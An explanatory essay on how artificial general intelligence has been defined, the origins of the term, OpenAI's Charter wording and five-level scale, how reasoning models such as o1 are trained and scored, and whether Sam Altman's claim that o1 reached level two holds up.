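# What Counts as AGI: Shifting Definitions, Graded Levels, and the Claim That OpenAI's o1 Reached Level Two

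## The words at issue: AGI, reasoning models and level two

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad cognitive ability at or above roughly the human level. Researchers, companies and journalists use the term for the field's long-term goal, but they disagree about which criterion a system must meet, and some think existing systems already qualify. In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began describing its progress with five levels instead of a single threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, placed a new model, o1, at the second level. To judge that placement, readers need to know what people have meant by AGI, what kind of model o1 was, and what the second level means.

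### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. In it Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, argued that molecular manufacturing and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off an uncontrollable arms race. He used the term for AI systems that equal or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where people would otherwise have to think. His examples were running a mine or a factory, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. He did not require such systems to be conscious or to resemble a brain, so long as they could replace people at the task. He also expected real systems to develop in odd and varied forms and to bypass human equivalence,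 which would make it hard to name a date when machines reach it.

Gubrud's phrase did not spread. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel popularised the same words a few years later without knowing of Gubrud's paper. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too, as he explained in a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, but *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, dates the coinage to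 2001 and the book to 2007.

One existing alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured. Goertzel objected that its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to systems such as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. He also objected that the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it had a mind really has one.

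The term "AGI" set broader ambitions apart from systems like Deep Blue. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that it caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, especially games, and forgotten the goal of broadly capable machines. Twenty years ago, AGI was easy to distinguish from narrow AI because every working system was narrow. Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, told the magazine that the term was pejorative because it implied that only some of her colleagues had a serious goal, although much of the "narrow" work later helped advance machine intelligence.

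The book's definition, which Burnell and colleagues reproduce, required a system to have some self-understanding and "autonomous self-control", to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and to learn to solve problems that were unknown when it was built. It does not include human performance, the yardstick used by Gubrud and most later definitions. Goertzel also conceded that "general" was a troublesome word, because no real intelligence is totally general and systems can only be more or less so. The people who launched the term therefore already thought of generality as a matter of degree, and Goertzel went on to propose a formal definition that separated generality from the degree of intelligence.

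### The Charter definition

The best-known definition of AGI today comes from OpenAI's charter. The company published it in April 2018 and committed to making AGI benefit all of humanity, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Each condition in that definition is looser than it looks.

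"Highly autonomous" describes a system that acts largely without human direction. A program that answers one question and then waits for the next has little autonomy, however good its answers are. OpenAI did not specify how autonomous a system must be, so it is unclear whether one that can work alone for an afternoon would qualify, or only one that can run a project for a year.

"Outperform" is stricter than "match" because a system that only equals people doesn't qualify. But the comparison group is unspecified. It could be the average adult, the average person who does the job for a living, or the best in the profession, and a system might beat the first years before it beats the last. It is also unclear whether a system outperforms a translator only when its translations are better, or also when they are slightly worse but cost almost nothing.

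"Most economically valuable work" is an economic test, so a high exam score is at best indirect evidence of AGI, because taking exams is not paid work. "Most" allows for exceptions, so a system could fail at some occupations and still be AGI. But the share of work a system can do depends on whether one counts occupations, tasks, hours or wages. The wording also does not exclude physical work such as nursing, building and cooking, which makes up a good part of paid work, so a system confined to a computer might pass under one method of counting and fail under another.

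OpenAI has not kept to this wording. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor work. A model that reasoned better than nearly everyone but could not carry out a week's work unaided would arguably meet this description but not the first. In 2026 Altman published new principles for the company, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described as putting less weight on AGI than the Charter had. OpenAI still uses the term in *Our principles*, where it expects to collaborate at times with "other AGI efforts".

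### What a reasoning model is

o1 belongs to a class of systems now known as reasoning models, and it was OpenAI's first. The starting point is an ordinary language model such as GPT-4o, the company's main model in the summer of 2024. A language model produces text in small pieces and predicts each piece from everything before it. Given a hard mathematics problem, it may start on the answer at once, and it then has very little room to work anything out.

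Researchers had found partial remedies before o1. One, from 2022, was to prompt the model to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before it answered. The model predicts each step from the text so far, so later steps can build on earlier ones. Another was to have the model solve the same problem many times and take the most common answer. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) give the example of Minerva, a language model that was tested on MATH, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) made up of mathematics problems. Its score rose from 33.6% to 50.3% with this kind of vote, though the gain levelled off before 100 attempts.

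A reasoning model's chain of thought is itself trained, through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for success. OpenAI has never disclosed exactly how it trained o1. *o1 a technical primer*, which tries to reconstruct the method from the company's public remarks, concludes that the model learned to search among possible lines of thought within its own chain, without a separate search program. The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more open about a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and its procedure gives the general idea. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes 16 complete attempts. An automatic check rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. The training algorithm then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely, and the process repeats with other problems. According to the Stanford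 slides, the model's accuracy and the length of its responses increased together during training.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1 on 12 September, describes similar behaviour in the finished model. Through reinforcement learning, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into easier ones, and try another approach when the current one failed. OpenAI chose to hide o1's chain of thought from users and show them only a model-generated summary.

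o1 also differed from GPT-4o in how much computation it used while answering, known as "test-time compute". OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think, though it plotted computation on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies the amount by the same factor. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest for strong American high-school students. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Because all three o1 scores came from the same model, any statement of how good it was at mathematics has to specify how much computation it was allowed.

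It also has to specify the version. The public received o1-preview that day, an early release that solved about 45% of the same problems with one attempt at each. The 74% came from a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The gain also varied by task. Human raters who compared anonymised answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o strongly preferred o1-preview in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

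### Five levels, and two meanings of "Level Two AGI"

Two months before that release, in July 2024, Bloomberg had reported that OpenAI was using a five-level classification internally. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* summarised the document that Bloomberg reproduced:

1. Chatbots: AI that can converse in ordinary language.
2. Reasoners: AI with human-level problem solving.
3. Agents: systems that can take actions.
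4. Innovators: AI that can aid in invention.
5. Organizations: AI that can do the work of an organization.

OpenAI's leaders told employees at the time that their systems were at level one and "on the cusp" of level two. On 18 September, six days after OpenAI announced o1, Altman said that the model's reasoning was taking the company to the beginning of level two, according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024).

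It is then easy to call o1 a "Level Two AGI", a phrase with two very different meanings. It can mean that o1 had reached the second stage on a path that ends in AGI. The Decoder described the scale this way, as a means of tracking progress towards AGI, and equated the fifth level with the Charter definition. The outlet inferred this match itself, and the match is loose, since a system might run one kind of organization well and still not outperform people at most valuable work. But if it roughly holds, a system at OpenAI level 2 is not AGI by OpenAI's own definition and is three levels short of it.

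The phrase can also mean that o1 was AGI at the second level. Axios wrote of five levels "of" artificial general intelligence, which, read literally, makes every system on the list a kind of AGI, including the chatbots at the lowest level. ChatGPT would then have been AGI before o1 existed. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's Charter, which reserves the term for systems that outperform humans at most valuable work.

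If OpenAI's levels are steps on a path to AGI, the claim that o1 reached level two concerns only problem solving, and one can accept it while believing that AGI is decades away. If the levels are grades of AGI, the claim means that AGI has arrived. The number is also confusing because Google DeepMind published a different scale in 2023, whose second level is called "Competent AGI" and has its own criterion. References to level two therefore need the company's name, as in "OpenAI level 2" or "DeepMind Level 2".

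OpenAI has since superseded o1 with o3 and then with a series of much stronger models. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that OpenAI has suggested AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its latest model, GPT-6 Astra. People still argue over what counts as AGI, and o1 remains a convenient case because the criterion for level two was short, OpenAI published o1's test results, and Altman, who announced that o1 had reached the level, ran the company that had drawn up the scale.

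The case raises questions about the term AGI. Why has AGI become harder to define as systems have come closer to it? Is it better to grade systems by level, settle on one fixed test, accept that AGI is already here, or give up the term? The case also raises questions about the claim that o1 reached level two. Did o1 solve problems at a human level, and which humans and which problems would that have to mean? Must a system pass through OpenAI's five levels in order, or could it reach a later level while still falling short of an earlier one? Who should have the authority to say that a model has reached a level, given what may depend on the answer?

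## Why the meaning of AGI becomes less clear as systems improve

Gubrud described AGI as able to take over human work in industry and war, while in Goertzel and Pennachin's book it had to have some understanding of itself. Nobody needed to choose between these descriptions as long as every working system fell far short of both. Now people who once seemed to share a goal disagree about whether OpenAI has reached it. Several changes led to this disagreement. Some suggest that AGI is close, while others suggest only that people have always used the word to mean different things.

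### Disagreement as a sign of nearness

In June 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared the pursuit of AGI to a drive to the Bay Area. A driver a thousand miles away does not need to know which towns belong to the Bay Area, because the route is the same either way, but the question matters on arrival. On this view, arguments over the definition of AGI arise because of progress towards it.

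An earlier post on the forum LessWrong, *Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near*, compares approaching AGI to planning a holiday in New York. People who live far away easily agree to buy plane tickets. As the trip approaches, they have to settle whether they meant the state or the city, Brooklyn or Broadway, and eventually which theatre and seats. The post concludes that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows how close it is.

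Differences in how people define AGI plausibly start to matter when it is near, but it is much less clear that disagreement about the definition is evidence that it is near. One reader replied that the same reasoning would imply the Second Coming is near, since people also disagree heavily about what it will look like. Another reply in the thread was that both ideas are too underspecified for anyone to assign them a probability. Disagreement supports the claim that AGI is near only to the extent that disagreement is more likely when AGI is near than when it is far away. But researchers already disagreed about the definition when AGI was far away, as the early descriptions show.

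Disagreement about whether a particular model qualifies as AGI is better evidence of progress. Hardly anyone in 1997 would have argued that Deep Blue met Gubrud's description, but informed people now argue about current models, which takes a system good enough to persuade some of them. Even so, companies gain attention and investment from claiming to have reached AGI, so the number of people making such claims is a poor measure of how close it is.

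### Jagged ability and diverging verdicts

Both travel comparisons assume that the travellers can stay together until late in the journey. Helen Toner's *The term AGI is almost useless* explains that if machines had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they would have met all the usual definitions of AGI at about the same time, as people expected. Their abilities turned out to be jagged instead, above the human level at some tasks and below it at others that people find easier, so definitions that depend on different tasks can be met years apart. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that serious people declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still put it a decade or more away.

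A commentary in the Taipei Times (2025) describes an extreme case in which a future language model can do almost any single cognitive task as well as a person, and even string tasks together, but is useless in an office. It would fail because it looks for the most likely consensus answer and never asks a question that nobody has thought of. Reasoning models don't fit this description well, because their training rewards correct answers over typical ones. But it is still logically possible for a system to match people on each task and fail at the job those tasks make up.

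The table below applies four definitions of AGI to three models. GPT-2 was OpenAI's 2019 language model, and GPT-6 Astra is its flagship as of September 2026. The definition by economic work comes from the Charter. The definition by human cognition uses a Google DeepMind wording that Toner quotes, "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". The definition by learning comes from the AI researcher François Chollet and requires a system to acquire new skills efficiently outside its training data. The definition by breadth alone requires only that a system can attempt an open-ended range of tasks, however badly. Informed readers could reasonably disagree about the cells marked "judgement".

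| Definition | GPT-2 | o1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic work | No | No | No (judgement) |
| Human cognition | No | No (judgement) | Arguably yes (judgement) |
| Efficient learning | No | No (judgement) | Disputed (judgement) |
| Breadth alone | Arguably yes (judgement) | Yes | Yes |

AGI can be defined in terms of economic work, human cognition or efficient learning. GPT-2 fails all three definitions, so the choice among them does not affect whether it counts as AGI, but that choice largely determines whether Astra does.

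The "no" for economic work rests partly on an argument by the writer Benjamin Todd. *Do we already have AGI?* argues that an AI counts as AGI only if employers would prefer it to a person for almost any job, which is clearly not yet the case. Some people reply that models are already intelligent enough and lack only "scaffolding", the surrounding software that turns a model into an agent. Todd thinks that some of the gaps are in the skills themselves, and that AGI hasn't been built until the scaffolding has. His test is stricter than the Charter's "most" work, and his example was Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model than Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Progress is fast, but Astra still misses more than a quarter of the marks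 on work done entirely on a screen. The benchmark doesn't directly test whether a model can do a job, so the "no" remains a judgement.

Whether a system counts as AGI under the definition based on human cognition depends heavily on the word "most". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has used a stricter definition, which Toner also lists: a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. A system that lacks even one of them would not qualify. Goertzel told Musser that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If he is right, Astra could have most human cognitive capabilities and still not meet Hassabis's definition.

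The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet. He would expect it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason better. Current models fail badly by that standard, but it is higher than the human one. Chollet's wording also leaves open whether a model that has read nearly everything might pick up an unfamiliar skill quickly. The table lists learning as "disputed" because the evidence about Astra's training and its later learning can support opposite conclusions.

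### New standards for old tests

People have also changed the criteria after machines met them. Musser observes that whenever programs advanced, in chess, in Go and then in conversation, the field redrew the boundary between machine and human to keep them apart. The same has happened to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Advisor Perspectives' *What We Need to Talk About When We Talk About AI* (2023) calls the method primitive by today's standards. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AGI considered harmful*, asks for a harder version with no time limit and judges who know the weaknesses of language models.

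One commenter on LessWrong attributed such revisions to motivated reasoning by people who do not want to admit how capable AI has become. That is sometimes fair, but chess shows that it can't explain every revision. People treated chess as a mark of intelligence because a person who plays it well has to plan, remember and calculate, and can usually apply those abilities to other things. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining vast numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. Its victory showed that a machine could win at chess without general ability, which made chess a weaker test of intelligence than people had assumed.

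Passing a test like this is good evidence of general ability only if systems without general ability rarely pass. Deep Blue played champion-level chess without general ability, so researchers who dropped chess as a criterion had learned that it was a poor test. Language models have similarly weakened Turing's test. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so a human-sounding conversation is weaker evidence of other human abilities than it would have been in 1950.

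A change of standard is dishonest when the critic raises the bar but can't name any ability that the test was meant to guarantee and the successful system lacks. A reason for distrusting a test is also more credible if the critic gave it before a machine passed. *AGI considered harmful* does fairly well on timing. It appeared in the debate over o3, OpenAI's model of 2025, and called human-level scores on two puzzle benchmarks, ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI before AI systems had reached those scores. The post also set a harder goal in advance, which was for AI to replace a journalist, a research assistant or a paralegal with no more supervision than a person in that job would need.

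Standards for AGI have moved down as well as up. Mitchell has observed, Scientific American reports, that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Gubrud's examples of running a mine or a factory would not all fit that description. There is a reasonable case for the change, since a mind can be general without physical dexterity. But physical tasks were removed because they proved difficult, not because anyone had found physical skill to be a bad proxy for general intelligence, and that is a worse reason than researchers had for removing chess.

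*The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how a company's technically correct claim to have built AGI could mislead the public if the standard has been lowered. The essay compares this to giving a word like "soul" a narrow scientific definition that a robot could meet by recognising itself in a mirror. News reports would announce that the robot had a soul, and most readers would understand the word in its old sense.

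### Generality and superhuman ability

Meanwhile, many people have raised the standard for AGI without any test in mind. Goertzel and the other pioneers expected machines to eventually surpass people, and Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point." They therefore distinguished AGI from superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive domains. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says that many people who use the term AGI now mean superintelligence, and that others are asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul.

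Musser treats generality and level of intelligence as independent dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Those early models arguably count as AGI if the term means generality, but even Astra is a doubtful case if it means superhuman ability across the board.

Current reference works still distinguish AGI from superintelligence. CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* describes AGI as a system at the human level of learning, reasoning and cognitive performance, and superintelligence as one that surpasses even the most advanced humans in every cognitive domain. Everyday speakers distinguish them less carefully, which is partly understandable because AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. If a developer keeps improving a system until its weakest ability reaches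 the human level, its strongest abilities, which passed that level years earlier, will be far beyond it. Under any definition that requires all human abilities, the first AGI would therefore already be superhuman in many respects. Although the two concepts remain distinct, there may never be an AGI whose abilities are all merely at the human level.

Toner's account suggests another cause, which is that existing models have moved into the range of things "AGI" could mean. For two decades people used the term for something far more capable than the systems of the day. Anyone who still wants to refer to something that far ahead has to use "AGI" for something higher or find another word. Toner suggests "superintelligence", which she admits is just as fuzzy, because it is still far enough beyond current systems to indicate a direction. If she is right, that term will also become less useful as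 systems improve.

How people react to the claim that o1 reached Level Two AGI depends on what they take AGI to mean. Those who take it to mean superhuman ability will find the claim absurd, while those who take it to mean broad ability will wonder why no system qualified before 2024.

### OpenAI's changing words

Companies have added to the confusion by rewording their own definitions, and OpenAI has the longest public record of doing so. Its founding announcement in December 2015 used the term "human-level AI", as quoted in the AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. Its 2018 Charter made autonomy and paid work the criteria for AGI. Simon Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the Charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019, so OpenAI's later definitions have not formally replaced it.

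OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, used the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". The post mentions the Charter's promise to assist rivals in the last stages of development, but not that its own definition differs from the Charter's. It also plays down the moment AGI arrives, saying the first AGI "will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence".

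OpenAI returned to that idea after it began releasing reasoning models. "We used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment," says OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, but the company now sees the first AGI as one point in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Altman had similarly predicted in a 2024 interview that he and his interviewer would not agree on the month or even the year of AGI's arrival. MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, complains in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that it is unclear what OpenAI means by "continuous". The complaint has some force, because continuous progress can still cross a threshold, as when a growing child becomes taller than her mother. OpenAI changed its view of the path to AGI but left open what a system must be able to do to count as AGI.

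Altman used the term AGI in several ways during 2025, and *Artificial General Intelligence*, in the newsletter The Enlightened Spectator, collects his statements. In January he wrote that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", without specifying which understanding he meant. The same month Bloomberg quoted him as calling AGI "a very sloppy term" and saying that, for each of OpenAI's five levels, some people would call it AGI. In February his essay *Three Observations* called the term weakly defined, then described AGI as "a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". By August, according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI, is not a super* (2025), he thought it was "not a super useful term". He argued that one definition involves doing a significant amount of the world's work, but the nature of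 work keeps changing, so what a system must do to meet that definition changes too.

The principles that Altman published in April 2026 keep OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but do not define AGI. In them, OpenAI aims to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible and warns of a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. OpenAI repeats the mission in *Built for broad benefit*. The company has since promised everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". TechRadar's *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want* points out that this plan assumes people agree on what an AGI would look like.

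When OpenAI launched Astra in September, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether the new model qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

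OpenAI's latest statement, an essay of 30 November 2026 by Altman and Brockman, proposes limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company wants to base capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI treats as a rough stand-in for IQ. Outsiders could check a perplexity score, but it measures neither autonomy nor the ability to do paid work, the two criteria in the Charter.

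The same model can fare differently under these wordings. o1 clearly fails the Charter definition because it answered questions and had little autonomy. Under the wording of *Three Observations*, it is a borderline case because it solved difficult mathematics problems and did well in coding and data analysis, which one might call "many fields". Whether it did so at a human level is a separate dispute.

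The Enlightened Spectator suggests two readings of this history: either OpenAI began with a rough approximation and revised it as the field learned more, or it stretched the term when it wanted to raise money and backed away when precision became a legal or regulatory burden. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, took the second view in 2025, when he described the retreat from the word as a way to avoid regulation while building ever more powerful models. OpenAI had contracts that depended on the term, so it had a motive to be careful with it. But the wordings alone can't establish why OpenAI changed them. The case for honest revision would be stronger if the later definitions were more precise than the first, or if OpenAI had explained why it replaced "work" with "smarter". The differences could also have arisen because staff wrote each page for a different purpose without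 checking the others.

### A vague concept or an empty one?

The remaining dispute is over what this disagreement shows. Toner concedes that many useful concepts are fuzzy, including love, life and justice. A defender of AGI can add that "tall" has no exact boundary, yet some people are clearly tall and others clearly are not. AGI also has clear cases. A pocket calculator and Deep Blue fail every definition in the table. A machine that did every job better than people, and learned each new one as quickly as they do, would meet all of them. Astra falls somewhere in between, where disagreement is normal for a vague word.

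Critics raise more fundamental objections. The Taipei Times commentary argues that most AI research treats intelligence as a more or less linear measure with humans as the reference point. If no such measure exists, choosing a point on it more carefully will not help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, add that the arrival of something so momentous ought to be obvious. The Enlightened Spectator objects that claims about AGI are unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what evidence would count against them. This last objection is strong against "generally smarter than humans" but weaker against Chollet's definition or the Charter's, since researchers can at least design tests of learning and count the kinds of work that machines do better.

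Calling AGI an "empty" concept therefore seems too strong, because an empty concept would not have clear cases at both ends. But "vague at the edge" understates the problem. Two people who disagree about who is tall are using the same scale, and they could settle the matter by agreeing on a height. Todd and Bach could not settle their disagreement by agreeing on a threshold, because one is asking about jobs and the other about how much a system must read before it can think. Jaggedness makes AGI look more like the New York comparison, where some travellers turn out to have had different destinations in mind, than like Irving's, where the drivers are heading for one region with an uncertain border.

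We can partly test whether AGI is one concept by seeing how far apart in time systems meet its different definitions. If the gaps are only a year or two, the differences will have mattered little, and it will be reasonable to treat AGI as one concept with an imprecise boundary. If the gaps are long, the word covers several concepts. One gap is already fairly long. Toner thinks ChatGPT was general in a meaningful sense when it appeared in November 2022, and four years later Todd's test of preferring an AI for almost any job still looks unmet. Nobody yet knows how long the gap will be between meeting definitions based on human cognition and meeting those based on paid work.

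However, we cannot determine by measurement which of these achievements should count as AGI, because the answer depends on what someone wants to know. An economist who studies unemployment has good reason to reserve the term for a machine that can do most jobs, and would learn little from hearing that a model had become broad, clever, or quick to learn if employers still preferred to hire people.

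## OpenAI's five levels and the case for placing o1 at the second

A company can track its progress against smaller milestones even if people mean different things by AGI. OpenAI's executives and senior leaders drew up five such milestones in 2024 and presented them to staff at an all-hands meeting on 9 July. Bloomberg made them public two days later in a report that appeared on Bloomberg Law as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024) and, at full length, in Gulf News as *OpenAI develops system to track progress toward human-level AI*.

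At the same meeting, OpenAI's leaders demonstrated a research project involving GPT-4. A person familiar with the discussion told Bloomberg that the company thought the project showed new skills that rose to human-like reasoning. Axios noted that Reuters had separately reported on "Strawberry", a project aimed at human-level reasoning. Strawberry turned out to be the code name of o1. OpenAI wrote its criterion for level 2 before it announced o1, which counts in its favour. But its leaders had probably seen early results from the work that led to o1, so they may have chosen the milestone knowing roughly what the next model would be good at.

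Bloomberg described the levels as a work in progress. OpenAI planned to share them with investors and other outsiders, collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and perhaps change them. It does not appear to have published a full specification since. Outsiders have five names with a short description of each, some details in Bloomberg's report, and Altman's summaries, one of which he qualified with "roughly". Nobody outside the company knows of a test or a pass mark for any level.

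### Two wordings of level 2

Bloomberg's report described OpenAI's level 2 in two ways. The document it reproduced has only "human-level problem solving", while the article's text describes systems that can do "basic problem-solving tasks" as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Quartz repeated only the doctorate wording. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024), an article for Fortune, used both descriptions without noting the difference.

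The short wording does not specify which humans a system must equal, so one could reasonably apply it to a model that solves problems about as well as a typical adult. The doctorate wording compares the model with a more educated person, but it is more lenient in two ways. It covers only "basic" tasks, so a model would not have to do original research. The person also has no tools, and a chemist without a calculator, reference book or search engine is much easier to match than one who has them. The comparison is fair if the model has no tools either, but it provides little evidence of who would do better in a laboratory.

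The table below shows how three imaginary models would fare.

| Imaginary model | "Human-level problem solving" | Basic problems, as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
|---|---|---|
| Equals a typical adult at most problems, but loses to people with doctorates | Meets it, if "human" means a typical adult | Does not meet it |
| Equals physicists at advanced physics, but often fails simple everyday puzzles | Unclear | Does not meet it |
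| Equals people with doctorates who work from memory, but loses to them when they have a computer | Unclear | Meets it |

The model in the middle row is the most instructive. People with doctorates can solve the simple problems that most other adults can solve, so a model that often failed at those would not equal them at basic problem solving, however well it did in advanced physics. Because the word "doctorate" brings to mind difficult exam questions, a company that wanted to show it had reached the level would naturally point to scores on graduate-level tests, but those scores alone would not show that its model could also solve simple problems.

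Neither wording specifies how many kinds of problem a system must handle. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* describes level 2 as human-level problem solving "across a broad range of topics", which would rule out a model strong only in mathematics and coding. Axios's summary of the document doesn't include the phrase, and Tom's Guide may have added it. The addition would matter because o1's gains over GPT-4o were very uneven across subjects.

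### What Altman claimed for o1

Altman made his first claim, that o1 was taking OpenAI to the beginning of level two, in a conversation with T-Mobile's chief executive at the carrier's Capital Markets Day in September 2024. He was modest about the model. Axios reported that he compared o1 to GPT-2 and told the audience to expect improvements as large as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4. When unveiling o1 the week before, he had called it "still flawed, still limited". McKay (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*, also reports that he described o1 as the "GPT-2 stage" of a new kind of AI.

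Altman was firmer two weeks later at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. The company did not invite the press or stream the event, according to Willison (2024), but Latent Space's *DevDay 2024* (2024), a podcast recorded there, includes the closing session. In it, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, asked Altman how close the company was to AGI. Altman replied that OpenAI was trying to stop talking about AGI as one general thing because the word had become "so overloaded". He listed the five levels and said of o1, "I think we clearly got to level two."

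OpenAI had not released a stronger version of o1 between the two events, so developers at DevDay still had only o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. Altman had told the T-Mobile audience that the full o1 would be a lot better. His two statements are compatible, since a system at the beginning of level two has reached level two. But "clearly" suggests the question was nearly settled, and Altman gave little support for that. He called o1 "a very smart model" that could do impressive tasks, and did not mention the comparison with people who have doctorates or any test results.

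Altman immediately added that o1 "doesn't feel AGI like in a few important ways". He predicted that most of the audience would probably not call even a level 3 system an AGI, "though maybe some of you would". He described the ability to speed up scientific discovery, which roughly corresponds to level 4, as a very important part of AGI. He was therefore placing o1 at least one level, and by his own standard probably two, below the point where he would expect to call a system an AGI.

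Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AGI is becoming a "less useful term"* (2024) reports that one of Altman's employees went further, saying that OpenAI had already achieved AGI and that this was "even more clear with o1". In the same month, December 2024, Altman again put o1 at the second level and complained that people used "AGI" for everything from a system close to o1 to true superintelligence. It is a mistake to attribute the claim that o1 was AGI to OpenAI, because it was one employee's opinion and the company's chief executive had told developers otherwise.

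### The case for levels

Altman adopted a scale because arguing about whether a model was an AGI took up time without clarifying what the model could do. He said at DevDay that whenever OpenAI finished a system, its staff used to ask in what way it was not an AGI, and the answer was easy. A robotic hand that could handle a Rubik's cube or a program that played the video game Dota obviously lacked most human abilities. With o1, the question had become harder to answer.

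A scale of levels lets people who define AGI differently agree about some of the facts. Two developers who disagree about whether a model is an AGI can still agree that it can reason through a problem but can't work on a task alone for several days. They can also agree that it has improved since last year, which a yes-or-no verdict wouldn't show if the answer were still no.

Levels also suit the way Altman and Weil expect AI to develop. Altman expected a smooth exponential curve, with a blurry period during which people would disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Weil recalled that people used to imagine it arriving overnight. Altman compared the blurry period to what happened with the Turing test, which he had once considered a very clear milestone. Machines went past it during a "fuzzy period", and hardly anyone cared. He allowed for one possible exception to the smooth curve, an AI system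 better at AI research than all of OpenAI. This felt to him like an "important discontinuity", but he immediately added that it was probably wrong to think of it that way.

The levels are also supposed to indicate what to build next. Altman told the T-Mobile audience that the move from level one to level two had taken a while, but that the most exciting thing about level two was that it "enables level three relatively quickly". Weil explained at DevDay that an agent has to break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them, and that a model that can't reason will fail at the start. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is upgrading itself* (2024) reports that Altman expected agents to lead to level four, systems that innovate.

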